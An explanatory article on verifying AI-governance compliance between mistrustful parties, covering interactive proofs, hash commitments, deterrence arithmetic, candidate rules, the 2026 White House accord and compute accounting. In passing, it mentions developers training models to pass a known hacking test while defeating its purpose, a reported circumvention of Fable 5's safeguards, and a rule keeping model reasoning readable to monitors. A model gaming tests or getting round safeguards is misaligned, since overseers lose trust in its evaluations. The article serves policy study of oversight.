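# Verifying compliance with AI rules without trusting the party being checked

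## What it means to check compliance without trust

In AI governance, verification means checking claims about how someone built or used an AI system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists it separately from assessment, which means evaluating what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Governments or companies need verification when they want to agree on limits but each doubts that the others will keep them.

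Suppose two governments agree that nobody under their control will train an AI model above a certain size. A company in one country says it has kept to the limit, and the other government has to decide whether to believe it. The company could gain a lead by breaking the rule and lying about it, and its own government might help it lie. To verify the claim, the other government would have to establish that no training above the limit took place on any of the company's machines, anywhere. Inspecting the company's files would not settle the matter, because the company could forge them, and genuine files contain trade secrets that the rival would want.

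If states cannot check each other's compliance, they may never reach an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI work unless they can check that others do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

### What the company's claim refers to

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a prompt. Both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, which developers do on AI chips, specialised processors linked by the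 thousand in data centres by fast connections. A workload is any one job on these chips, such as a stretch of training or answering a prompt.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out the first detailed design discussed here, converts FLOP into numbers of chips. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, does about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which ten H100s could do in a year. A limit of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 1.16 million chip-days, or 13,000 H100s working for three months. These figures assume that chips run continuously at full speed. Real runs fall well short of that, so they need more chip-days.

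Shavit starts from the chips because hardware on this scale leaves a large physical footprint. But the location of the chips shows little about how they are being used. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. An inspector in a hall of busy chips cannot see whether they are doing one long forbidden training run or forty short permitted ones.

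### Prover and verifier

The party that runs the hardware and must show that it follows the rules is called the prover, and the party that checks is called the verifier. The terms come from computer science, where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) used them for two machines in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. Their prover has unlimited computing power and claims that a mathematical statement is true. Their verifier has modest power and can't work out the answer alone, so it asks the prover questions that depend on its own coin tosses. The procedure must ensure that the verifier almost always accepts a true statement and that no prover, whatever it does, can get the verifier to accept a false one except with a tiny probability.

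One of their examples shows how a weak verifier can do this. In arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 3 has no square root. Suppose the prover claims that some number has no square root modulo a number far too large for the verifier to test. The verifier picks a random number, squares it and tosses a coin in private. If the coin lands heads, it sends the square. If the coin lands tails, it sends the square multiplied by the disputed number. The prover then has to say how the coin landed.

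If the claim is true, the two kinds of message never overlap, and a powerful enough prover answers correctly every time. Modulo 7, with 3 as the disputed number, heads gives 1, 2 or 4 and tails gives 3, 5 or 6. If the claim is false, the two kinds look the same, and the prover can only guess. With 2 in place of 3, for example, both heads and tails give 1, 2 or 4. A lying prover passes one round half the time and twenty rounds in a row less than once in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need not trust the prover's machine, or even know what it is, provided that the verifier trusts its own coin. The same paper introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

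Some of this applies directly to AI. A company with a giant data centre can out-compute any inspector, and the inspector's best tool is random questions that the company cannot foresee. But the 1985 paper deals with proofs of mathematical statements, while the company's statement is about events in buildings. Verifying it requires linking those events to data that the inspector can test, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in making that link.

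Shavit distinguishes two settings. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies inside its borders. It can fine or prosecute them and require them to keep records, as it already does for financial transactions. In international oversight, other governments or an international body do the checking, as in nuclear arms control, and the party being checked may be a state backed by its companies. Such a state can make several firms each lend a small share of their chips to one secret run, so that an inspection of any single firm finds little. International oversight, which includes the opening case, is much harder because the cheater may command government hackers.

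Shavit poses the same problem for both settings: find the smallest set of checkable actions that the verifier can demand of the prover and that would let it detect, with high probability, any violation of the training rules. The set should be small because every demand costs money and puts secrets at risk. Shavit expects provers to accept a 1% overhead on their computing costs far more readily than a 20% one, and notes that in arms control the strictest conceivable checks may make states less likely to comply. Because detection is only highly probable, some cheating will go undetected; the paper's worked examples aim for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within thirty days of its end. Detection also doesn't guarantee prevention, since the forbidden model may already exist when the verifier learns of it, though the verifier can try to catch a run before it is complete by setting its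 detection threshold at a fraction of the agreed limit.

### Fixing a record before anyone asks for it

Verification would fail if the prover could rewrite its records after learning what the verifier wanted to see. The standard way to prevent this is to use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash, or to find two different sets of data with the same hash.

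A commitment is a hash handed over in advance. Suppose the company writes a log of everything its chips did in January and gives the verifier only the hash. The verifier learns nothing about the contents. In June it asks for the log, or has somebody examine the log under conditions that both sides accept, and computes the hash again. If the company has altered a single line since January, the strings differ. (Where the data are easy to guess, such as a count of chips, the company has to mix in a long random number first; otherwise the verifier could hash every plausible count until one matched.)

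Once a company has committed to a log, it can no longer fit its account to the verifier's questions, although the log could have been false from the start. The commitment helps most when the company must make it before knowing what the verifier will learn by other means. Shavit proposes that a developer commit to its training data and settings at the start of a run, and that the chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments later on. When the developer commits, it does not know which weights the training will produce or when a chip will record them, so it cannot make up a false history that leads to exactly those weights. Shavit concedes that the method has a gap, because in some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, the data do not exist yet when the run begins.

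### What still has to be trusted

Checking compliance "without trust" means that the check would expose a lying prover with a known probability, so the verifier's confidence does not depend on the prover's good character. Both sides still rely on mathematics, such as the assumption that nobody can forge a hash, and each relies on some hardware of its own, as the verifier in the 1985 paper relied on its coin. Someone also has to inspect the chips in person, because the prover keeps them in its own building for years, and hardware security specialists generally hold that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for the physical damage that most such attacks leave behind.

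The party being checked may also have reason to distrust the inspector, who could be a spy, since the weights of a leading model are worth stealing. The stricter designs therefore aim for a system in which neither side has to rely on the other's honesty or chips. Shavit's design doesn't fully meet that aim, because it needs chipmakers who will not build a back door for the prover and a small set of computers, the trusted cluster, that both parties accept as a place to examine secret evidence. Baker and colleagues see ways around every obstacle they identified, but report that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

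### Why self-reports and compulsory audits are not enough

Most existing law on advanced AI relies instead on self-reporting, in which the developer assesses its own risks and publishes the result. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, places California's frontier AI law, New York's and parts of the European Union's AI Act in this group, and describes a new Illinois law as a step beyond them.

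Governor JB Pritzker signed that law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028, these larger companies must hire independent third parties to audit their compliance every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's Attorney General enforces the law, and from January 2027 the law forbids material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk. Industry groups resisted the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that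 aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

An independent audit is better evidence than a company's word. But the Illinois audits cover whether a developer follows its safety framework, not whether it has carried out a training run that it left out of its records. Audits also depend on local law for their force. A developer that lies to an Illinois auditor can end up facing the Attorney General, but a foreign government cannot compel testimony in the developer's country and has no reason to believe an auditor licensed there. Technical verification can therefore supplement legal compulsion within a country, but must largely replace it between rival countries.

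### The prover who cheats only if it can hide it

How strong the checks must be depends on the kind of cheater they must guard against. Cryptographers traditionally considered semi-honest parties, which follow the procedure but try to learn more than they should, and malicious parties, which may do anything at all. Protection against semi-honest parties is efficient but weak, while protection against malicious ones is strong but often too inefficient to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a party in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of commercial and political life, where firms and institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure. Shavit treats the prover as a covert adversary, meaning a company or state that may profit from breaking the rule but will try only if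 it can go on looking compliant.

Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. In their basic procedure, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it. A party that has rigged one copy gets caught half the time. With ten copies and all but one opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. Cheating can still succeed under such a scheme, but each attempt carries a serious risk of detection. The deterrence factor applies only when a party attempts to cheat, so one that cheats on one day in a hundred and behaves on the others cannot get caught on more than one day in a hundred, however good the checks.

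The prover will weigh that risk against what it stands to gain. As a rule of thumb, cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a secret training run is worth 100 units to the company and exposure would cost it 400 in fines, lost contracts and sanctions, the chance of detection must exceed 100/400, or 25%, for cheating to be a losing bet. The expected cost is 80 at a 20% chance of detection, which is less than the gain, and rises to 120 at 30%. This assumes that the company keeps its gain even after exposure, which is realistic for model weights, since anybody who has them can copy them unnoticed. If exposure also wiped out the gain, the threshold would fall to 20%.

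The verifier can get by with fewer inspections if penalties are heavier. With a penalty of 1,000, a 10% chance of detection would be the break-even point. But if the run is worth 500 and the penalty is 400, even certain detection does not deter. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might value the run more than it feared the penalty, and only a check that catches the run before it produces that advantage would help. Deterrence also depends on how likely the prover thinks detection is. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat can never be sure it has prepared for all of them.

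False alarms weaken deterrence. Aumann and Lindell require that their procedure never produce a false accusation, but chips fail and records get lost in any real data centre. If an honest prover has a 5% chance of suffering the same penalty by mistake, honesty becomes less attractive, and in the example the chance of detection must exceed 30% to compensate. A mismatch should therefore lead to further questions before anyone announces a violation.

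If there were no penalty for refusing to answer, a prover could avoid detection by refusing whenever an answer would expose it. Shavit therefore treats refusal as an indication of guilt, as a financial auditor would. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to write this into an agreement. The parties can presume that a refusal points to a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or they can make refusal itself a violation, so that the verifier does not have to prove what the prover was hiding.

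A refusal to be inspected is stronger evidence of cheating when an honest prover would have less to lose by cooperating. Suppose that one prover in ten is cheating and that nine in ten cheats would refuse an inspection. If the inspection would expose trade secrets, perhaps half of the honest provers would refuse too, and a refusal would raise the probability of cheating only from 10% to about 17%. If the inspection protects those secrets well enough that only one honest prover in twenty refuses, a refusal would raise it to about 67%.

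## Rules that the verifier values and the prover can accept

How much an honest prover loses by cooperating depends largely on which rule the verifier wants to check. A company can report how many chips it ran last year without revealing much, but to show that no customer used its model to plan a cyberattack, it might have to hand over its customers' conversations. Negotiators therefore have to choose a rule and the evidence for it together, in a combination both sides can accept.

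A rule is valuable to the verifier if it covers conduct that leads to real harm, a breach would matter, and the verifier could detect a breach. A ban on models with an odd number of weights would be easy to check but pointless. Inspectors could not check compliance with a ban on training models "for hostile purposes", even though it would target real harm, because they cannot observe a developer's purpose.

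The prover can accept a rule if, for the prover, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The benefits may include limits on rivals, access to foreign markets and the return of chip sales that governments have restricted. The drawbacks are the overhead of the checks, the secrets that may leak, the uses of AI that the prover gives up, and the risk that somebody will abuse the verifier's powers.

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a regulator expects 100 units of harm from AI if it does nothing. Under rule A, a company reports its total chip-hours once a year. Under rule B, inspectors read every prompt and test every model.

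| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm that the rule covers | 10% | 80% |
| Share of breaches that the checks prevent | 90% | 90% |
| Harm prevented | 9 | 72 |
| Regulator's costs | 10 | 20 |
| **Net value to the regulator** | **−1** | **+52** |
| Benefits to the company | 4 | 40 |
| Overhead | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss from leaks | 1 | 35 |
| Forgone uses | 0 | 5 |
| Risk of abuse | 0 | 10 |
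| **Net benefit to the company** | **+2** | **−20** |

The company can accept rule A, but the regulator would spend more on it than the harm it prevents is worth. The company would refuse rule B, even though it is well worth having for the regulator. Most of the company's loss under rule B comes from a 10% chance of losing model weights worth 350 units. If inspectors examined the same evidence on sealed computers that cut this chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall from 35 to 7. Even if the overhead rose from 10 to 12, the company's total costs would be 34 against benefits of 40, so the company could accept rule B and the regulator would still find it worth having.

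Real parties don't have such figures and must guess. When two states check each other, each is both verifier and prover, so each state's main benefit from accepting a rule is the harm it avoids when its rival also accepts it.

### Who gains from a rule that others can check

Companies have reason to want their competitors bound by the rules too, as do the rival states that Wagman (2026) discusses in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. According to Shavit, a responsible developer might prefer to leave out a dangerous capability but feel forced to build it because a less scrupulous rival is doing so. However, limits that lock in the current ranking suit the leader best, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

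The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues note that the restrictions affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. If the exporting country could check what buyers do with the chips, it could allow the harmless uses, and its chipmakers could regain customers. Without such checks, Shavit expects governments to increasingly ban the sale, or even the rental, of chips to anyone they do not trust.

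Shavit also argues that a government's inability to agree on limits with its rivals is a threat to its security. Ordinary citizens have a different interest in monitoring, because they have little say over private companies that own huge numbers of chips. Monitoring would make those companies answer to the public as well as to the market.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds several commercial benefits. Customers could find out which model is answering them, and countries that import AI services could buy ones that provably keep none of their data. Outside auditors, who today can mostly just ask a model questions, could safely examine its training data and weights. Compliance would be cheaper because a company could use one set of verification tools for its own standards, domestic law and international agreements. Companies also share the risk that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl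 could damage the whole industry, whoever caused it. These are predictions by supporters of verification, and neither Harack nor Shavit estimates how much a company would save or earn. The predictions give reasons why a prover might agree, but they don't establish that the benefits outweigh the costs.

### The candidate rules

Shavit lists what a verifier could learn by monitoring a training run: how much compute it used (measured in FLOP), what the training data contained, which settings the developer chose, and how well the finished model scores on agreed tests. Baker and colleagues add rules on deployment, the use of finished models. They point out that checking very different rules involves much the same work, because the verifier must find out which models, data and code the prover used and then test them against the rule. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,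 a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya starts with rules that the United States and China might sign and identifies four that may need checks able to withstand a determined cheat.

Reporting duties are the least demanding rules for a prover. A developer would disclose its large models, the compute used to train them and perhaps its safety test results. Shavit sees such reports as a way to alert regulators to new capabilities and to build confidence between competitors. Most provers could accept these duties because they reveal little and prohibit nothing. Their value is indirect, since a report gives others time to react to a dangerous model but does not stop anyone from building it. A report also has little value if the prover can leave out the training run that matters most.

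One of Cankaya's four rules is a stronger reporting duty. Developers would commit to every saved version of a model, the data behind it, and its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks). The developer risks exposing few secrets at this stage, but the verifier learns nothing about the model until somebody examines the records.

A cap on training compute forbids training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. Shavit cites evidence that compute is an indicator of what a model can do. The chips for a very large run are hard to hide, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned run is legal. But the developer must give up every model that would exceed the cap, including one for designing medicines, and a dangerous model that needs less compute remains legal.

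Baker and colleagues describe a narrower alternative, which is to halt further development or large-scale use of one model while it poses unmanageable risks. Breaking the halt would leave traces, since more training would produce a better-performing model with a suspicious history. The prover would give up less than under a general cap. However, someone has to decide when a risk is unmanageable, and the prover may not trust whoever decides.

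Limits on data and training methods address the source of some harms more directly. In Shavit's examples, a verifier checks whether a model's training text contains code for cyberattacks, or what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task. Baker and colleagues note that their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, because a small amount of forbidden training takes too little computing to notice. A total ban on some kind of biological data would therefore do little good if a few hundred documents were enough to cause harm. To prove compliance, the developer would also have to let somebody or something examine its data and settings, which are among its most valuable secrets.

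Another of Cankaya's rules would require developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Under the rule, developers would not build leading models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or would at least keep such models away from high-stakes decisions and tools. An inspector could tell from the code whether a model reasons in words, but not whether it needs the written reasoning to do its tasks or whether that reasoning accurately reflects its goals and actions, both of which Cankaya also requires.

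Capability thresholds apply to what a finished model can do, however it was trained. A rule might forbid the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill. Shavit also suggests combinations, such as forbidding a model to exceed a certain score if its developer used more than a certain number of FLOP to train it to write code by reinforcement learning. A capability threshold tracks harm better than a FLOP count if the test measures the right thing, but it is less predictable for the prover. Shavit noted in 2023 that nobody could reliably forecast a model's practical capabilities from the size of its training run. A company could therefore spend a large sum on a model and learn only afterwards that it is not allowed to use it.

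President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on AI relies on a threshold like this. According to Just Security, it instructs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", subject to government review before release. Harack points out that keeping the questions secret has an advantage, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. But if the level is also secret, an honest developer cannot tell whether its model is above it. Just Security's main objection is that the review is voluntary, so a developer can decline it.

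Required evaluations are easier to accept than bans. Baker and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of training compute. In one of their examples, developers test how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it and show through further tests that it has done so before large-scale deployment. Without this requirement, the tests would identify risks but not prevent harm. The verifier also has to establish that the developer tested the model it uses and not a less dangerous version.

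Shavit discusses a related duty to add safety measures to any model that would pose a severe accident risk without them. The measures may be expensive at first, and no company wants to pay for them while its competitors move faster without them. Once a rule has made every company pay, each may prefer to use its safer model anyway.

Cankaya's proposal for approved-model lists would let developers deploy only systems on the list, even inside their own company. To get on the list, a system might have to pass a standard set of tests. Covering internal use closes a gap in rules that apply only to public products, since a company could otherwise use a dangerous model in secret for its own research. The verifier has to match the work on the prover's chips to models on the list, which takes far more evidence than a FLOP count. The prover has to depend on the list-keeper, and a slow or hostile one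 could hold back its products.

Some of the same evidence can help the prover. Baker and colleagues include rules under which one country gives others access to a particular model, or to its best one. The recipients would want proof that the answers came from that model, and a supplier who could prove this would have a better product.

Bans on particular uses target the harm itself. Cankaya's examples include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help for unapproved users in high-risk areas such as biological or nuclear technology. Cankaya considers secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and secret training.

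To enforce such a ban, the verifier needs evidence of what went into the model and what came out. For a company, those inputs and outputs include customers' private data, and for a government they may include the work of its armed forces. The ban's value is also uncertain. A random sample would probably include some of the many thousands of messages that a fraud campaign takes, but it could miss a handful of answers about a weapon. Baker and colleagues raise a similar doubt about limits on military AI, because small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications.

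### Coarse rules and precise rules

Checking a limit on total FLOP reveals little about the prover's work, but total FLOP is a poor indicator of harm. A model that predicts protein shapes and one that breaks into computers might each take 10^25 FLOP. To tell them apart, the verifier needs data, code or test results, which the prover wants to protect.

Arms control has the same problem. In 2019 work cited by Baker and colleagues, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others that it complies, but not so much that it endangers the state. An inspector who visits every missile site to count the missiles also learns where they are, which would help an attacker target them. If the verifier needs more transparency than the prover can safely allow, they cannot reach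 an agreement, even if both would prefer limits to an arms race.

Rival states have sometimes agreed on how much to reveal to each other. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But unlike an inspector who learns where a missile is, anyone who copies a model's weights gains the model itself. Two AI powers may therefore have less room to agree than two nuclear powers did, unless they can examine the evidence without releasing it.

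Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not suffice against secret development or deployment because they provide so little information about compliance with rules like the four in the draft. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every workload, down to each single pass of data through a model, which would in principle let a verifier check any rule. This is a judgement about what rival states will need rather than a finding from a trial, and Cankaya asks readers whether the requirement tries to do too much.

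The case for simple thresholds is strongest when the parties mainly want to slow the growth of the largest models. A FLOP limit then closely matches their aim, and checking it may take little more than counting chips. An organisation with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even at full speed, so a verifier who is sure of the number of chips needs to know little else. Counting chips is not enough for an organisation with 100,000 H100s, which could finish the same run in twelve days.

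For such large provers, even a coarse rule may require detailed evidence. In Shavit's design, inspectors cannot tell from the weights on one chip whether they came from a large run or a small one. The prover must therefore keep a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate weights needed to reproduce a run) for every run that the inspectors happen to sample, however small. Even if the verifier learns only that no run broke the limit, someone or something must examine the details to establish this. A simple threshold therefore protects a large prover's secrets less than it seems to. Protecting them requires a way of examining the evidence that releases only the answer, which could also protect secrets under a precise rule.

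Thresholds can also determine who faces stricter checks. Under the Illinois law, a developer's duties begin at 10^26 operations, but larger runs are not banned. Shavit proposes a similar approach for the checks themselves, starting with simple tests that establish a few facts about a run and moving to more demanding ones only if needed. Most provers would then never have to open their most sensitive records.

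### How much checking a prover will bear

Shavit contrasts a 1% overhead with a 20% one, both measured per dollar that the prover spends on training compute. The running costs come from pausing chips while they record their weights, storing the prover's training transcripts until inspectors have checked them, and repeating pieces of the training on the inspectors' computers. One saved copy of a large model's weights may take up terabytes. Shavit expects all three costs to grow in proportion to the compute that the prover uses.

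Cankaya expects companies and politicians to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion and ideally less than $100 million. Both authors are estimating what provers would tolerate, and neither has shown that a working system could meet the limit. Cankaya adds that installation should take weeks or months, not years, which rules out waiting for a new generation of chips.

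The checks should also not make it easier to steal from the prover. Cankaya wants the verification system to be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors, and secure against both the owner and the verifier. This is hard to achieve because the owner controls the building and the verifier may be a state with skilled hackers. If the system fell short, a prover with valuable weights could lose more to theft through the checks than it gained from the agreement.

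Shavit also considers it ethically unacceptable to surveil individual citizens' computers, which enforcing rules on every small use of AI would require. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their methods to work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Excluding smaller-scale computing makes the rules more acceptable to the public but less valuable to the verifier, because people can run a forbidden model on ordinary graphics cards once it exists, and a little additional training can adapt a permitted model for harmful uses.

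Shavit's framework depends on the prover's continuing consent. A state can stop cooperating, just as it can leave an arms control treaty, so the rules must remain acceptable to it after it signs. If a state believes that its rival is cheating, or that it could soon win a race, it may decide that the burdens of complying outweigh the benefits. Companies have less choice under domestic law because a government can force them to accept burdens they would never take on voluntarily.

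### Rules that miss their purpose

A prover can follow a technical rule fully and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues stress that even after a verifier has proved that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or scored below a certain level on a test, someone still has to show that meeting the limit makes the world safer. They treat writing effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

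Fixed numbers also go out of date as chips and training methods improve. Suppose better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could stay within a limit of 10^26 FLOP and train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which would bring smaller organisations with fewer chips under the rule.

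Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Where nobody can write a precise rule, they recommend cautious thresholds and regular reviews that involve technical experts, policymakers and the people affected. Cautious thresholds also stop harmless projects, and the prover bears most of that burden.

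Cankaya wants a verification system that can adapt quickly to rule changes without new hardware, and that produces evidence rich enough to check many possible rules. This helps the verifier keep its rules relevant. But a prover that installs such a system cannot be sure what the verifier will use it for in five years, so the prover would want a say in every change.

### The danger of abuse

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A body that could see what every large data centre is doing would hold information that no government or company has today. If it could also switch chips off, it could favour some companies or countries over others.

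A recent case shows why developers might fear such powers, although it involved no verification system. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the American AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. Nineteen days later, Anthropic restored Fable 5 after private negotiations that left other developers with no clear guidance.

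Supporters of verification propose several safeguards. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to large-scale computing, thoroughly vet and constrain the monitoring devices, and use technology that lets a verifier test secret data without seeing them. For mechanisms that can also enforce a rule, such as chips that block forbidden work, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. Harack argues that inspection by computer code is safer than inspection by a person, because both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it will store and transmit nothing beyond the agreed result. Shavit adds that an authoritarian government could not use the proposed framework to suppress small-scale AI work, because the framework cannot detect it.

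Most of these safeguards protect data or limit the reach of the checks. They do less to constrain how a government uses its authority. In the Fable 5 case, the problem was that the government issued an order under criteria nobody outside it had seen. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass a law that would bind later administrations too. An international agreement would need something comparable, such as published criteria and a requirement that more than one state consent before anyone acts on a finding.

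### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the single-page document as voluntary. The six companies, which are the provers here, evidently found its terms acceptable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up those terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which require little sacrifice from a company.

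The accord, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, sets out four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

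The subjects are well chosen because they concern real and serious harms. But the accord falls short on the last part of the verifier's test, which is whether anyone could see a breach. The controls have to be "robust" and operate "as intended", but the accord does not define robust, and the company decides what it intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement also establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could run entirely different tests and both claim to comply.

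Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), negotiated binding agreements with companies over national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he judges the accord by the standard US law sets for those agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He finds nothing in the accord that legally compels a company to change its behaviour or that changes its commercial reasons to race ahead. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could prove such a statement false.

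Martin's reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to Republic World. But a commitment to do something undefined is still hard to check.

The parties later added dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, published after a December 3 meeting, listed the milestones the White House had announced. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

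An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a deadline. But a company can meet its deadlines by hiring a lenient auditor or writing itself weak standards. To judge whether the company's controls prevent harm, the outsider would need to know which tests the auditor runs, which results count as failures, and whether the auditor would find out about a model the company had not mentioned.

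## Dividing compliance into claims that can be checked

An auditor who examines every model on a company's list can still miss one that the company left off. The claim "we broke no rule" is always hard to confirm for this reason. A single forbidden training run would disprove it, but to confirm it the verifier would have to know everything the prover did in every building it controls. The prover can produce records of the runs it carried out, but those records don't show that there were no others.

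A verifier can get around this by counting something that every large violation uses up. Large-scale AI work needs chips, and an hour of a chip's full capacity can go to only one job. If the verifier knows how many chips the prover has and can trace nearly all their time to permitted work, too little time remains for a forbidden run. Shavit applied this idea to training, where proving which runs took place helps show that no forbidden run did. Baker and colleagues call the approach compute accounting and apply it to all large-scale use of AI chips.

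Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, for a total of 9 million chip-days. It reports 5 million chip-days of training, 3 million of inference and 600,000 of idle time and repairs, and the verifier confirms all of this. That leaves 400,000 chip-days, or 4.4%, unexplained. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.16 million chip-days at full speed, so it would not fit in the unexplained time. But if 400,000 chip-days were unexplained in each of three consecutive quarters, the total of 1.2 million would be enough. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained time forward from one period to the next.

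Baker and colleagues note that a chip may reach anything from under 1% to around 90% of its maximum speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. A prover could therefore run a job fast, claim that it ran slowly, and use the time saved for something else.

Other resources would be harder to account for. Electricity has countless uses, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up so little space. High-end AI chips have fewer uses outside AI, and thousands of them need a lot of room and power.

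### The four claims

Baker and colleagues started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's declarations about its nuclear material are both correct and complete. A declaration here is the prover's own report of which AI chips it has and what it used them for. The prover can keep the sensitive parts secret by handing over only hashes. Baker and colleagues split completeness into two claims, one about known chips and one about hidden ones. They also added a claim that the declared work follows the rules, because an accurate declaration can still describe a forbidden run. With correctness, that makes four claims for the verifier to check:

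1. The prover did the declared work as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The chips the verifier knows about did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared.
4. The prover has no large group of chips that the verifier does not know about.

A company that wanted to build a forbidden hacking model could make any one of these claims false. It could declare the training run as work on a weather model. It could describe the run truthfully and hope that nobody noticed the missing approval. It could leave the run out of its declaration, or train the model in a data centre that it had never reported. The unreported chips might also be in a back room of a data centre that inspectors visit regularly.

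If all four claims are true, the prover has complied. If the prover has no unknown chips, all its large-scale work ran on known ones. If the known chips did nothing undeclared, all that work appears in the declaration. And if the declaration is accurate and everything in it is permitted, all that work was permitted.

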